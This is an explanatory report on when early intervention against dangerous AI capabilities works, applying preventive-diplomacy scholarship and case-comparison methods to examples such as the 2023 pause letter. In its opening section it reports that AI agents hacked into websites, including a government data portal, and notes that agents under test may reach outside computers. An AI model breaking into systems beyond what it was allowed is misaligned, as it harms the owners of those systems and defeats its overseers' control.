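# Conditions under which early intervention against dangerous AI capabilities succeeds or fails

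## What is early intervention against a dangerous AI capability?

Early intervention against a dangerous AI capability is a deliberate step to prevent, delay or limit that capability before it causes serious harm. A capability is dangerous if it could cause large-scale harm, either because people misuse the AI system or because the system causes harm by itself. AI companies, scientists and governments have all taken or proposed such steps, and the hard question is when they work. Diplomats and political scientists have faced much the same question about wars. They use the term "preventive diplomacy" for diplomatic action, with or without coercion, to stop a likely conflict before large-scale violence begins.

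Cyber attack is the most familiar dangerous capability. A model that has it can find an unknown flaw in widely used software, write code to exploit it, and move through a network with little expert guidance. A criminal could direct such a model, but the model may also act without being asked. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

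The ability to help with biological weapons is dangerous because people could misuse it. A model could give someone with no laboratory training the kind of advice an experienced biologist gives a student, which would increase the number of people who can make and spread a pathogen. Automated AI research poses a less direct danger. Designing, running and interpreting the experiments behind the next AI system harms nobody in itself, but it makes other capabilities arrive sooner and leaves people less time to prepare for them.

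All three also have good uses. An attacker can use the same skill to find a software flaw that a company would use to find and repair it. This is one reason people who agree that a capability is dangerous can still disagree about restricting it.

### A few technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to any input. They are stored as a large computer file. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the developer's permission, and can usually train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

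Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A common approximation for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Governments are interested in this figure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

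A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a mock company network. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may still have it, since better tools or instructions might reveal it. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop.

### Preventive diplomacy

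Early intervention was practiced before it had a name. An essay from the United Nations (2011) traces it to Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Security Council. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, used that power to gather information and send emissaries.

The name comes from his successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, who explained it in August 1960 in the United Nations' *Introduction to the annual report of the Secretary-General*. The French edition, the United Nations' *Introduction au rapport annuel du Secrétaire général sur l'activité de l'Organisation* (1960), uses the term *diplomatie préventive*. Hammarskjöld argued that the UN could do very little about a dispute once it plainly belonged to the contest between the American and Soviet blocs. It could do more about disputes outside that contest, because both blocs had an interest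 in keeping a local conflict from drawing them in.

He worried most about power vacuums. Where order had collapsed, one bloc might move in just to keep the other out, and the other would then respond. The UN, committed to neither bloc, could fill the gap temporarily and so give each side some guarantee against the other's next move. He named Suez and Gaza, Lebanon and Jordan, Laos, and the Congo as places where it had done so.

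Hammarskjöld also thought the method might apply to disarmament. He argued that the powers could look for points where their common wish to avoid something worse outweighed their separate security interests, and he saw a de facto agreement of that kind taking shape on nuclear tests. A few paragraphs later he extended preventive diplomacy to the economic gap between rich and poor countries, so the term had already broadened within the document that introduced it.

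The meaning of preventive diplomacy broadened further after the Cold War. In January 1992 the Security Council asked Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali how to strengthen the UN's capacity for such work. His answer, the United Nations' *An Agenda for Peace* (1992), defined preventive diplomacy as action to keep disputes from arising, keep existing disputes from escalating into conflicts, and limit the spread of conflicts once they occur. The tools he listed were confidence-building measures, fact-finding, early warning, the deployment of UN forces before fighting starts, and demilitarised zones. The United Nations' *Preventive Diplomacy* (2011) still included limiting the spread of conflicts.

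Bruce Jentleson, an American political scientist who had served in the State Department, thought the term "preventive diplomacy" covered too much. In *Preventive Diplomacy and Ethnic Conflict* (1996), he found that people were applying it to everything from mediation to the eradication of poverty and environmental preservation. He proposed separating four kinds of diplomacy by how likely violence is, how soon the diplomats want results, and what they are trying to do.

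| | Normal diplomacy | Developmentalist diplomacy | Preventive diplomacy | War diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of violent conflict | Low | Potential | Imminent | Existing |
| Time frame | Ongoing | Long term | Short to medium term | Immediate |
| Main aim | Manage relations | Economic development, state building | Prevent crises and wars | Limit and end the war |

Jentleson leaves out wars already under way because the last clause of Boutros-Ghali's definition blurs the difference between preventing mass violence and containing it. Scholars of prevention, like scholars of war, need a threshold for what counts as a war, in their case to mark where prevention ends. He leaves out long-term development because including it would make the category too broad. He accepts that poverty and weak institutions can lead to war, and that it is worth working on them. But he follows the Carnegie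 Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, a body of scholars and former officials, in distinguishing a long-term structural approach from immediate steps to build a "firebreak", and he uses the term only for the latter.

Jentleson counts coercion as part of preventive diplomacy because, he argues, diplomacy often needs the threat of force behind it, and sometimes the use of force. Other writers had limited preventive diplomacy to nonviolent dialogue and excluded the use of armed forces.

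### From wars to capabilities

This report keeps both of Jentleson's boundaries, placing early intervention between long-term improvement and emergency response. Long-term improvement, such as better computer-science teaching, may well make a country harder to hack in twenty years, but it doesn't target a particular capability, and nobody could tell afterwards whether it had prevented one. Emergency response includes rebuilding hospitals and power grids after an AI-assisted attack. Early intervention can be coercive or voluntary.

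On one point the definition has to depart from his. Jentleson asks that the conflict be imminent. Some ways of limiting an AI capability take years to have any effect, so a step can count even when the capability is still some way off, provided that someone has named the capability and given reasons to expect it. The position of a capability then falls into one of four stages:

1. Foreseen. No system has the capability yet, but people with relevant knowledge have explained why one probably will.
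2. Present in a laboratory. At least one developer has a model with the capability, whether or not anyone has measured it. Few people can reach the weights.
3. Released. People outside the laboratory can use the capability. If they do so through the developer's own computers, the developer can still watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model.
4. Widespread. Many independent parties hold the capability, because they have copies of the weights or have built comparable models themselves. No single decision can take it back, although people can still reduce the harm, for instance by repairing vulnerable software.

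A capability does not have to pass through these stages one at a time. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals and posts them, the capability can go from the laboratory to widespread use within days. Harm can also occur before release, since an agent under test may reach computers outside the laboratory.

The comparison with war is weakest at onset. People notice when fighting breaks out, but a model can have a dangerous capability for months before anyone runs the test that would reveal it, so those who want to act early may not know which stage they are in. People who act earlier usually have more options but less evidence, and much of the dispute over timing comes from that trade-off.

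### Who can act, and with what

Individual researchers can act alone at the start, developers control what leaves their laboratories, and governments can compel both. Some measures require several governments to act together.

| Instrument | Who can use it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld publication or release | Researchers, journals, developers | A method or a set of weights stays with its makers, or goes only to users they choose |
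| Moratorium | Scientists, developers, governments | Those doing a kind of work stop for a fixed time, or until they have met a stated condition |
| Capability threshold | Developers, regulators | A test result triggers safeguards or a halt announced beforehand |
| Control of chips | Governments, chip makers | Export rules limit who can buy the processors that large training runs need |
| Treaty | Governments | States accept common limits and, if they can agree on it, inspection |
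| Crisis channel | Governments | Officials on each side can reach the other quickly when an AI incident threatens to escalate |

Chip control suits the foreseen stage because it limits training compute, which can slow a developer that has yet to train a model. It does much less against someone who already holds the weights, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. It also strains diplomatic relations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips as the backdrop to the two presidents' meeting of 19 November 2026. Withholding a release is easier to arrange, since one company can decide to do it alone, but its decision binds nobody else.

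A treaty could bind rivals, but it is the hardest instrument to obtain. In a Straits Times report published before the November meeting, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Of the instruments in the table, the crisis channel is the closest to what Hammarskjöld had in mind, which was to keep a local incident out of the rivalry between great powers. It is also unusual there because a telephone line removes no capability from anyone. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, describes a case in which it would help. AI agents might get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders from either government, and it is currently unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not launched a deliberate attack.

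### Four outcomes

People who call an intervention a success may mean that someone made a commitment, that conduct changed, that the intervention averted a harm, or that the restraint lasted. Each of these can happen without the next.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows that a government can agree to a pause without immediately changing what it does. According to the United Nations essay, Acting Secretary-General U Thant asked on 24 October for a pause of two to three weeks, in which the Soviet Union would stop shipping arms to Cuba and the United States would suspend its naval quarantine of the island. Nikita Khrushchev accepted the next day, but Soviet ships kept sailing towards the quarantined waters. President Kennedy did not commit to the pause and replied that the key was to remove the weapons.

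U Thant then made a smaller request, that Soviet ships keep away from the interception area for a limited time and that American ships do all they could to avoid a direct confrontation. Both leaders agreed, and Khrushchev reported that he had ordered his ships to stay out. The request changed the two sides' conduct, but it is much harder to establish whether it prevented a war. Kennedy wrote afterwards that U Thant's efforts had "greatly facilitated both our tasks", but he and Khrushchev settled the crisis through their own letters and messengers, and might have managed it without the pause. The essay appeared in the UN's own magazine, which is a reason to discount somewhat its generous view of a Secretary-General's influence.

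American and Chinese diplomacy on AI had produced mainly commitments by late November 2026. The September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, but with plans for a line to report incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two sides also agreed on a regular dialogue, which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

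The incident line can change conduct only if the officials at each end learn of incidents. Lee and Hedlin warn in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that officials may not currently learn of them. No American federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have passed reporting laws. It was also unclear before the November meeting what would count as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

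The claim that an intervention averted a harm is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened if one thing had been different. Jentleson treats this as the first difficulty in judging any preventive effort. Counterfactual claims need their own tests, whether they concern successes or missed opportunities. He adds that success comes in degrees, and that avoiding the worst outcome is an achievement even if the underlying dispute remains.

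He also warns that success may not last. Ethnic groups may be at war again a year after mediators calm them, or peace may hold only because peacekeepers stay indefinitely. Jentleson suggests borrowing an idea from foreign aid, where countries "graduate" from a programme once they can do without it. In AI, a developer might withhold a model that is good at finding software flaws, only for a competitor to release an equivalent six months later. The restraint would not have lasted, but if software makers used those six months to repair the flaws such a model can find, much of the harm may still be prevented.

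## How can a missed opportunity be told from one that never existed?

A missed opportunity is a point at which someone did not take, or carried out badly, a known and feasible action that would plausibly have led to a better outcome. Apparent missed opportunities are easy to find after a disaster, but only some of them were real. People who know how events ended notice the warnings that came true, forget the ones that did not, and imagine that the untried option would have worked as well as its supporters hoped.

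Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University, and Jane Holl, executive director of the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, developed a way to tell a missed opportunity from one that never existed. Their paper, *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997), starts from the premise that early action requires timely warning, which specialists accept even when they disagree about what prevention includes. But warning is not enough, partly because officials have reasons to resist it, and George and Holl list seven ways an opportunity can still be wasted.

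### Seven types of missed opportunity

The examples in this table come from Jentleson's account of the conflicts of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No response | Those who receive the warning do nothing | Outside governments had evidence of mass killing in northern Somalia in 1988 and did not act |
| Poor analysis | Ample information arrives, but officials misread it | Reports of extremist plans in Rwanda in early 1994 did not lead officials to expect mass killing |
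| Too slow or too weak | The step is sensible but late or small | A UN force deployed slowly in Rwanda, with under a third of the recommended troops |
| Misconceived | The step rests on a wrong idea of the problem | Once the killing began, UN officials considered separating the two armies or leaving, and overlooked protecting civilians |
| Inconsistent | Governments are firm in one place and passive in another | NATO did not answer the shelling of Dubrovnik in 1991, though Washington later gave Serbia a firm warning over Kosovo |
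| Incomplete | A necessary part is missing | Outside governments supported power sharing in Rwanda without tough measures against those who broke the agreement |
| Contradictory | One step undoes another | Germany recognised breakaway Yugoslav republics although international envoys wanted recognition to wait for a general settlement |

Each type calls for a different comparison with what happened. If nobody responded, an analyst has to imagine an action and guess how others would have reacted to it. If the response was slow, the analyst changes only the date of a recorded action, which is easier to defend. A contradictory response may be easier still, because the analyst only has to remove the harmful step.

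Poor analysis is a difficult explanation for a missed opportunity because better analysis doesn't stop a war by itself. Anyone who blames the analysts must also show that officials would have acted if they had understood the danger.

### Three strengths of claim

George and Holl also separate claims by how much they assert. The strongest claim is that a better outcome would surely have followed. A more careful claim is that a better outcome might have followed if somebody had taken a specific step. The weakest is that a better outcome was possible, with no step named.

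Hardly anyone can show that an earlier step would surely have prevented a disaster, because that means ruling out every other cause that might have produced it. The weakest claim, that something might have helped, is almost impossible to refute and gives an official no guidance for next time. Most useful claims therefore take the form "this particular step might have prevented the disaster".

A claim can also be modest about the size of the effect. Warren Zimmermann, a former American ambassador to Yugoslavia, argued that if Western governments had kept to their principle on recognising the republics, "less blood would have been shed in Bosnia". He sounds certain, but he claims only a reduction in bloodshed, and Jentleson remarks that he does not overclaim. Jentleson himself does not say that any particular policy would have prevented ethnic cleansing in Bosnia or would certainly have rebuilt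 the Somali state. He argues only that neither failure was inevitable.

### The tests

George and Holl's tests begin with explaining what happened, because an analyst who cannot do that has no basis for describing a different course of events. Jentleson argues that political leaders stirred up the violence in the Yugoslav wars for their own purposes. If so, diplomats could at least have had an opportunity, because leaders who calculate may change their plans when outsiders make violence less worthwhile. Many people in the early 1990s instead blamed hatreds going back centuries, which would have left diplomats little opportunity. That theory cannot easily explain Jentleson's evidence that Serbs and Croats in Croatia had lived together in relative contentment until May 1991.

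The alternative must also have been possible, and people must have known of it at the time. Jentleson calls this "knowable and do-able at the time". Proposals made before the disaster are good evidence because they show that the idea does not come from hindsight.

"Possible" is harder to define, because a government may have had the troops and aircraft but been unwilling to use them. If unwillingness makes an action impossible, no opportunity is ever missed, since every failure to act shows that somebody was unwilling. But ignoring willingness would count anything a government had the means to do as an opportunity. A workable compromise is to call an action possible if the same government, or one like it, accepted similar sacrifices elsewhere at about the same time.

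The causal chain from action to better outcome should be short. If a claim depends on five steps, and each has an 80% chance of going as hoped once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This affects how far back an analyst should look. In Jentleson's account, American support for the Somali dictator Siad Barre in the 1970s and 1980s contributed to the eventual collapse of the state. In July 1991 the government of Djibouti tried to organise a peace conference on Somalia and asked the UN for support, but the UN refused, saying the matter was too complicated. The American policy may have done more harm, but it is easier to defend the claim that the UN missed an opportunity, because fewer things had to go right between its support for the conference and a better outcome.

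Finally, a missed opportunity should have an identifiable turning point, a date at which events could still have gone either way. Some processes have none. State collapse, for example, lacks clear turning points, according to Zartman's *Introduction* (1995) to a book on collapsed states. AI capabilities present a similar problem when they improve a little with each model and no single release marks the change from safe to dangerous.

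George and Holl also caution that people who believe prevention works, as they do themselves, tend to overstate the number of missed opportunities. Each one they find supports their belief, and nobody can rerun events to prove them wrong. Studying false alarms partly corrects this bias, because an analyst who studies only disasters will find a warning before almost every one and will not see how many similar warnings came to nothing.

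In *Cowardly Lions*, René Wadlow (2014), who worked in Equatorial Africa in the early 1960s, recalls that he always predicted the former Belgian Congo would break down and split into several states. President Mobutu held it together for far longer than Wadlow expected. Wadlow was right that the state was weak, but an official who acted on his forecast would have been decades early.

### Naming the alternative

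Wadlow was reviewing *Cowardly Lions* (2005), in which I. William Zartman, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, applies this kind of analysis to six conflicts in the Balkans, Haiti, Lebanon, Liberia, Somalia and Zaire. He follows each from beginning to end and identifies alternatives that outsiders could have chosen. He argues that these were feasible and would have reduced the violence or kept the state from collapsing, and asks why nobody chose them.

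Other people can check a claim about a missed opportunity if it names the alternative. The Djibouti request can be checked because it has a date, a government that asked, an institution that could have agreed, and a stated reason for refusing, whereas "the world should have done more" is too vague to examine. The request also suggests how *Cowardly Lions* can fit with Zartman's view that state collapse lacks turning points, since an analyst can identify a moment when somebody had to decide without claiming that the whole conflict depended on that decision.

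The last part of the method, asking why officials decided against the step, guards against hindsight. A critic who never asks will count justified decisions as missed opportunities. The opportunity was real if officials were inattentive or did not want the expense, but not if they had a good reason, such as a more urgent crisis elsewhere or a well-founded fear that the step would make matters worse.

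Zartman does not claim to be neutral. He holds that "analysis is always hortatory, serving as the basis for action", so George and Holl's caution applies to him. Anyone who searches an entire conflict for alternatives will also find many, and a few will seem plausible by chance. Wadlow thinks Liberia never had a state to collapse, and that outsiders cannot create state structures and competent administrators by themselves. If he is right, at least one of the proposals fails from the start because it rests on a wrong explanation of what happened.

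### Testing a success

The same tests apply in reverse to a claim that somebody seized an opportunity. Its supporters must show that the harm was likely without the action, and that the action, and not something else, prevented it.

Macedonia, a former Yugoslav republic, is one of Jentleson's examples of relative success. Harm was likely because Croatia and Bosnia had both descended into war, and Macedonia had its own ethnic tensions and a border with Serbia. The UN sent about 1,000 soldiers, about 325 of them American, before any serious violence began. But the United States had also warned Serbia against violence in Kosovo, European observers had arrived, and private organisations were running programmes to reduce tension. Jentleson says credit is widely shared, which makes it hard to know which of these steps another country should copy. Serbia's leaders may also have been too busy in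 Bosnia to want another war.

Successes can be harder to establish than failures. Suppose, for example, that a harm has a 30% chance of occurring if nobody acts and a 10% chance if somebody does, and that acting never causes the harm. In 100 such situations, acting would prevent the harm in 20.

- If nobody acts, harm occurs in 30 of the 100. Acting would have averted it in 20 of those, so a critic who calls one of these disasters a missed opportunity is right 67% of the time.
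- If somebody acts every time, 90 of the 100 pass without harm. In 70 of those nothing would have happened anyway, so a supporter who credits the action with a peaceful outcome is right only 22% of the time.

The action is equally effective in both cases. If the chances of harm rise to 90% without action and 30% with it, the critic is still right 67% of the time, but the supporter is now right 86% of the time. Establishing that an action succeeded therefore depends mainly on evidence that harm was likely without it.

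This is a version of the first of Jentleson's three measurement problems, the reliance on counterfactuals. He compares it with the study of deterrence, where a country that does not attack may have feared retaliation or may never have planned to attack. He proposes giving a theoretical reason why events would have gone differently, then supporting it with as much evidence as possible.

Successful prevention leaves little evidence. A war produces graves, trials and commissions of inquiry, but nobody investigates a war that did not happen, and the person who warned of it may look like an alarmist. The best evidence of successful prevention is usually an opponent's abandoned plans, or what happened in similar places where nobody acted. For a software flaw, it might be a record of attackers trying to exploit the flaw after the developers had fixed it.

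For the second problem, degrees of success, Jentleson wants a scale that allows for partial success but isn't so loose that any outcome counts as one. He would apply it to failures too, so that analysts can identify policies that did some good even though the overall effort failed. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) similarly places intelligence warnings on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. A scale like this works best when people agree beforehand what would count as failure, because otherwise a policy's supporters can keep lowering the standard until the policy meets it.

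The third problem is success that later breaks down, and Macedonia illustrates it too. In 1996, Jentleson called it a case in progress and refused to predict what would follow. The UN force left in 1999, and an armed conflict broke out in 2001. The conflict refutes any claim that the force had secured a lasting peace, but not the claim that it helped to keep the Bosnian war from spreading. Anyone who claims success should specify what the action prevented and until when.

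### The pause letter of March 2023

The best-known proposal to stop AI development is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

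Laboratories and independent experts were supposed to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. The signatories said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. To show that society can hold back a dangerous technology, they cited human cloning, changes to inheritable human genes, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics.

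Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later passed 31,000. But only a handful of companies, including OpenAI and Google, had the chips, money and staff to train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so most signatories had no such training to pause. Even Stability AI was known mainly for generating images.

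No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. OpenAI replied that it had already spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4, and in April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a secondary reference page, companies kept accelerating while governments treated the subject with new urgency. In George and Holl's terms, the laboratories and governments did not respond to the central request. But calling that a missed opportunity assumes that an opportunity existed, which the tests are meant to check.

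Nobody stopped, which the signatories blamed on an "out-of-control race". If they were right, each company kept going because it expected the others to, and the opportunity depended on someone persuading several rivals to stop at once and prove to each other that they had. OpenAI's reply suggests that its managers also thought their existing safety work was adequate. In that case, stronger evidence of danger would have mattered more than a way to coordinate. A pause probably required both, but the letter did little to provide them.

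A pause was certainly a known option, since thousands of people had signed a call for one. Its feasibility is much more doubtful. Developers decide when to start training, so they could have waited, but no one could measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had not published the model's size or training compute, and the signatories did not say whether power meant compute, test scores or something else. They also asked for the pause to be verifiable without describing how anyone would verify it.

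Governments were in no better position to enforce a halt. To do so, they would have needed new regulators dedicated to AI and a system to track large pools of computing power, both of which the signatories asked for elsewhere in the letter. Governments could hardly have built these quickly enough to impose the immediate halt that the signatories wanted.

The causal chain is also long. The companies would have had to stop, agree on protocols within six months, and keep to them once competition resumed. The protocols would then have had to work on later systems that behaved quite differently from GPT-4, and prevent some harm that would otherwise have occurred. Several of those steps look less than 80% likely, the figure used in the earlier example. The pause itself would have delayed AI progress by less than six months, because chip makers would have kept selling processors and researchers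 would have kept finding more efficient methods. Any link between the missing pause and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents more than three years later is indirect.

It is easiest to argue that the spring of 2023 was a turning point. Few companies needed to agree, GPT-4 had made politicians pay attention, and waiting would only add competitors and money. But no event was about to close off the choice. If Altman's statement was accurate, a pause in those months would have required little sacrifice from OpenAI, but for the same reason it would have held back little. The signatories also listed many dangers, from propaganda and job losses to losing control of civilisation, and tied the halt to a model rather than to a particular dangerous capability. It was therefore unclear what result would justify resuming.

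Some people might instead call the letter a partial success, because later that year the United States obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies and issued an executive order on AI, and Britain hosted an international AI summit. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed to these actions. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out of control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that several governments were already working on rules for high-risk AI, and the British government published its approach on the day of that report, far too soon for the letter to have prompted it. The release of GPT-4 may have prompted both the politicians and the signatories to act.

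The claim that an immediate and verifiable six-month pause was a missed opportunity is therefore weak. It fails mainly on feasibility, because nobody had a way to define or check the limit. The best candidate for a missed opportunity is a smaller step. In 2023 the leading developers could have agreed to let outside experts audit their next models against a common protocol, whether or not they stopped training. This needed no new law, and the letter had already suggested outside audits. It might have given the developers better-tested safeguards by the time their models became more dangerous, but rivals might not have agreed to it. The best evidence on that point would be internal company records from that spring, particularly any that show whether executives considered a joint arrangement and what they expected their competitors to do.

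## How does comparing cases show which conditions matter?

The tests for a missed or seized opportunity deal with one case at a time, and one case rarely shows which condition mattered. Several things may have kept the peace in Macedonia, and a researcher who looks only at Macedonia cannot separate their effects. Other cases have some of the same conditions in different combinations, so comparing cases can help show what success depends on.

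Alexander George devised a method for comparing cases, called structured, focused comparison, partly to discourage officials from relying on a single historical analogy when they face a new problem. George and Bennett also write in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison* that political scientists produced many case studies after 1945, but each writer was guided by personal interests and the available records, so nobody could combine the findings.

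### Structured, focused comparison

The comparison is "structured" because the researcher asks the same general questions about every case, and "focused" because the researcher looks only at the aspects of each case relevant to the study's aim. For example, a researcher can study the Cuban missile crisis as a case of deterrence, crisis management or negotiation, and each use requires different evidence.

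The researcher starts by defining the class of events, since every case must be an instance of the same thing. George and Bennett find that narrow classes work better than broad ones, so they prefer a study of protracted military interventions to one of all interventions. But few early interventions against dangerous AI capabilities are complete, so a narrow class would contain few cases. Adding weapons treaties, research moratoria and preventive diplomacy gives more cases, but they are less alike. A reasonable compromise is to take ideas about the conditions from diplomacy and check them mainly against attempts to limit technologies. George and Bennett call a preliminary study of a little-tested theory a "plausibility probe", and they warn against using the label to excuse weak evidence.

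Researchers should choose cases because they bear on the question, even if others are more interesting or better documented. Some cases are especially useful because they are hard for a theory to explain. George and Bennett describe how Scott Sagan compared two theories about organisations that handle hazardous technology. One held that good organisations can keep it safe, and the other that serious failures will happen anyway. Sagan tested them on American nuclear weapons, where military discipline, ample money and an impressive safety record all favoured the first theory. He still found near misses that only the second theory could explain, and these were much stronger evidence for it than near misses at a badly run factory would have been.

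The questions have to be general enough to apply to every case. "Why did the UN refuse Djibouti's request?" applies only to Somalia, whereas "Did people who could act receive a warning they could use?" applies to any case. The researcher also has to decide how finely to describe the outcomes. When Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied deterrence, they found "success" and "failure" too crude, because there were several types of failure and each had a different explanation.

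Finally, the researcher traces the steps from supposed cause to outcome, which political scientists call process tracing. Suppose somebody claims that inspections stopped a government from building a weapon. The claim fails if the inspectors never reached the relevant sites. Evidence that they did reach them adds little support, because the government may never have wanted the weapon. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls this a "hoop test", which a claim must pass but gains little by passing. Minutes in which ministers cancel the programme for fear of inspectors would be a "smoking gun". They would strongly support the claim, but failing to find them would hardly weaken it, since ministers may not write such things down.

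Researchers also need to read documents critically. George and Bennett ask who is speaking to whom, for what purpose and in what circumstances. They mention a scholar who spent a year in a national security office and saw officials deliberately distort the classified record of important decisions. AI companies also choose what to publish about their own restraint, so their accounts deserve similar suspicion. Anyone who builds an explanation from one set of records should test it on another, because it will naturally fit the first.

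### The six case questions

Six questions adapt this method to early intervention. Each has a yes-or-no form, with "yes" as the answer that should favour success.

| Case question | What a yes requires | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Usable warning | People able to act learned of the danger in time, and in enough detail to choose a step | Preventive diplomacy |
| Interest in restraint | Those who had to hold back would rather that everyone did than that nobody did | Arms control |
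| Number of parties needed | A few parties could make the restraint work by themselves | Preventive diplomacy |
| Terms acceptable to rivals | No rival had to accept a lasting disadvantage | Arms control |
| Compliance that can be checked | Cheating would probably have come to light while others could still respond | Arms control |
| Bearable cost at that date | Those who had to act could afford the money, delay or political trouble | Preventive diplomacy |

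The diplomatic questions come from a dispute over whether prevention is practical. Vayrynen's *Towards Effective Conflict Prevention* describes advocates who presume that early action is easier because fewer parties are involved, the issues are still specific, and early measures give more for the money. Critics answer that governments cannot summon the foresight and political mobilisation that prevention needs in complex emergencies, and that it is neither cheap nor free of risk. Vayrynen found that hardly anyone on either side had systematically studied real conflicts. Early action may not bring the advantages its advocates presume, so a comparison should check how much warning there was in each case, how many parties were involved and what acting early cost.

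*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of works that draw on nuclear history, includes two of the arms control questions. Hatz reports that proposals for limiting military AI often focus on well-defined capabilities where a limit is mutually desirable and technically feasible, which includes being verifiable. Whether the terms are acceptable is a separate question, because a government may want everyone to hold back and still reject an agreement that would preserve a rival's lead. One of the works she reviews explains the Soviet rejection of the American plan for international atomic control this way.

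The two traditions overlap. George, writing about diplomacy backed by threats, also wanted specific terms and provisions for verifying them.

The pause letter of March 2023 shows how the scoring works. It gets a yes for involving few parties, because only a handful of companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, but a no for verifiable compliance, because the signatories offered no way to check it. Interest in restraint is harder to score, since nobody outside the companies knows whether their managers would have welcomed a pause that bound everyone. George and Bennett want researchers to state their scoring rules so that others can see whether they would reach the same answers.

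George wanted the results stated as conditional generalisations about when an instrument is likely to work and when it is very unlikely to. He had in mind statements like "Treaties rarely hold where rivals cannot check compliance", which a case could count against, rather than "Treaties work", which is too broad.

### Agreement, difference and possibility

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways to find a cause by comparing cases. In the method of difference, the researcher compares two cases that differ only in one condition and the outcome, and infers that the condition caused the different outcomes. In the method of agreement, the cases differ in almost everything but share one condition and the outcome. In George and Bennett's example, if teenagers are difficult in both tribal and post-industrial societies, the cause is probably their stage of development and not how their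 parents raised them.

Few pairs of historical cases differ in only one condition. A researcher can often get a closer match by comparing a single case before and after one condition changed. If a moratorium began to fail soon after new companies entered the field, for example, comparing the years before and after their entry keeps the technology and most of the people the same. Even then, something else may have changed at the same time.

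Mill's methods also work poorly when success has several possible causes. One moratorium might hold because inspectors can check it, and another because the only maker of an essential part refuses to sell it. The method of agreement would discard both causes because the cases share neither. Social scientists call it "equifinality" when different causes lead to the same outcome.

Kurzman (2025) writes in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* that Mill proposed these methods for the natural sciences and explicitly rejected their use in the social sciences, where he preferred to reason from general principles, somewhat as astronomers do. Seawright similarly argues that, under many current definitions of causation, comparing cases has no inherent logical link to finding causes. George and Bennett therefore use process tracing to check whether some other difference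 between the cases explains the result.

A comparison also needs negative cases, in which the outcome did not occur. There are far too many to study them all. In every year of modern history, dozens of countries have had no revolution, but most of them reveal little about what causes revolutions. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to use a negative case only if the outcome could have occurred. In a study of successful early interventions, the negative cases are failures that could have been successes, and the tests for a real missed opportunity help to identify them.

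The rule can become circular. Suppose a researcher decides that success is impossible without a way to check compliance, and so leaves out every attempt that lacked one. Every remaining case then has a way to check compliance, so the comparison cannot show whether having one matters. To avoid this, the researcher should use other grounds to judge whether success was possible, and should keep doubtful cases in. The pause letter is a doubtful case, but dropping it would remove evidence about what happens when nobody can check compliance. *Appendix F*, a note on case selection for a later study, adds that the rule suits research that sorts cases into types better than research on probabilities.

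### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if success never occurs without it, and sufficient if success always occurs with it. In their comparison of research traditions, Mahoney and Goertz associate this view of causes with qualitative research, whereas quantitative researchers usually estimate a condition's average effect.

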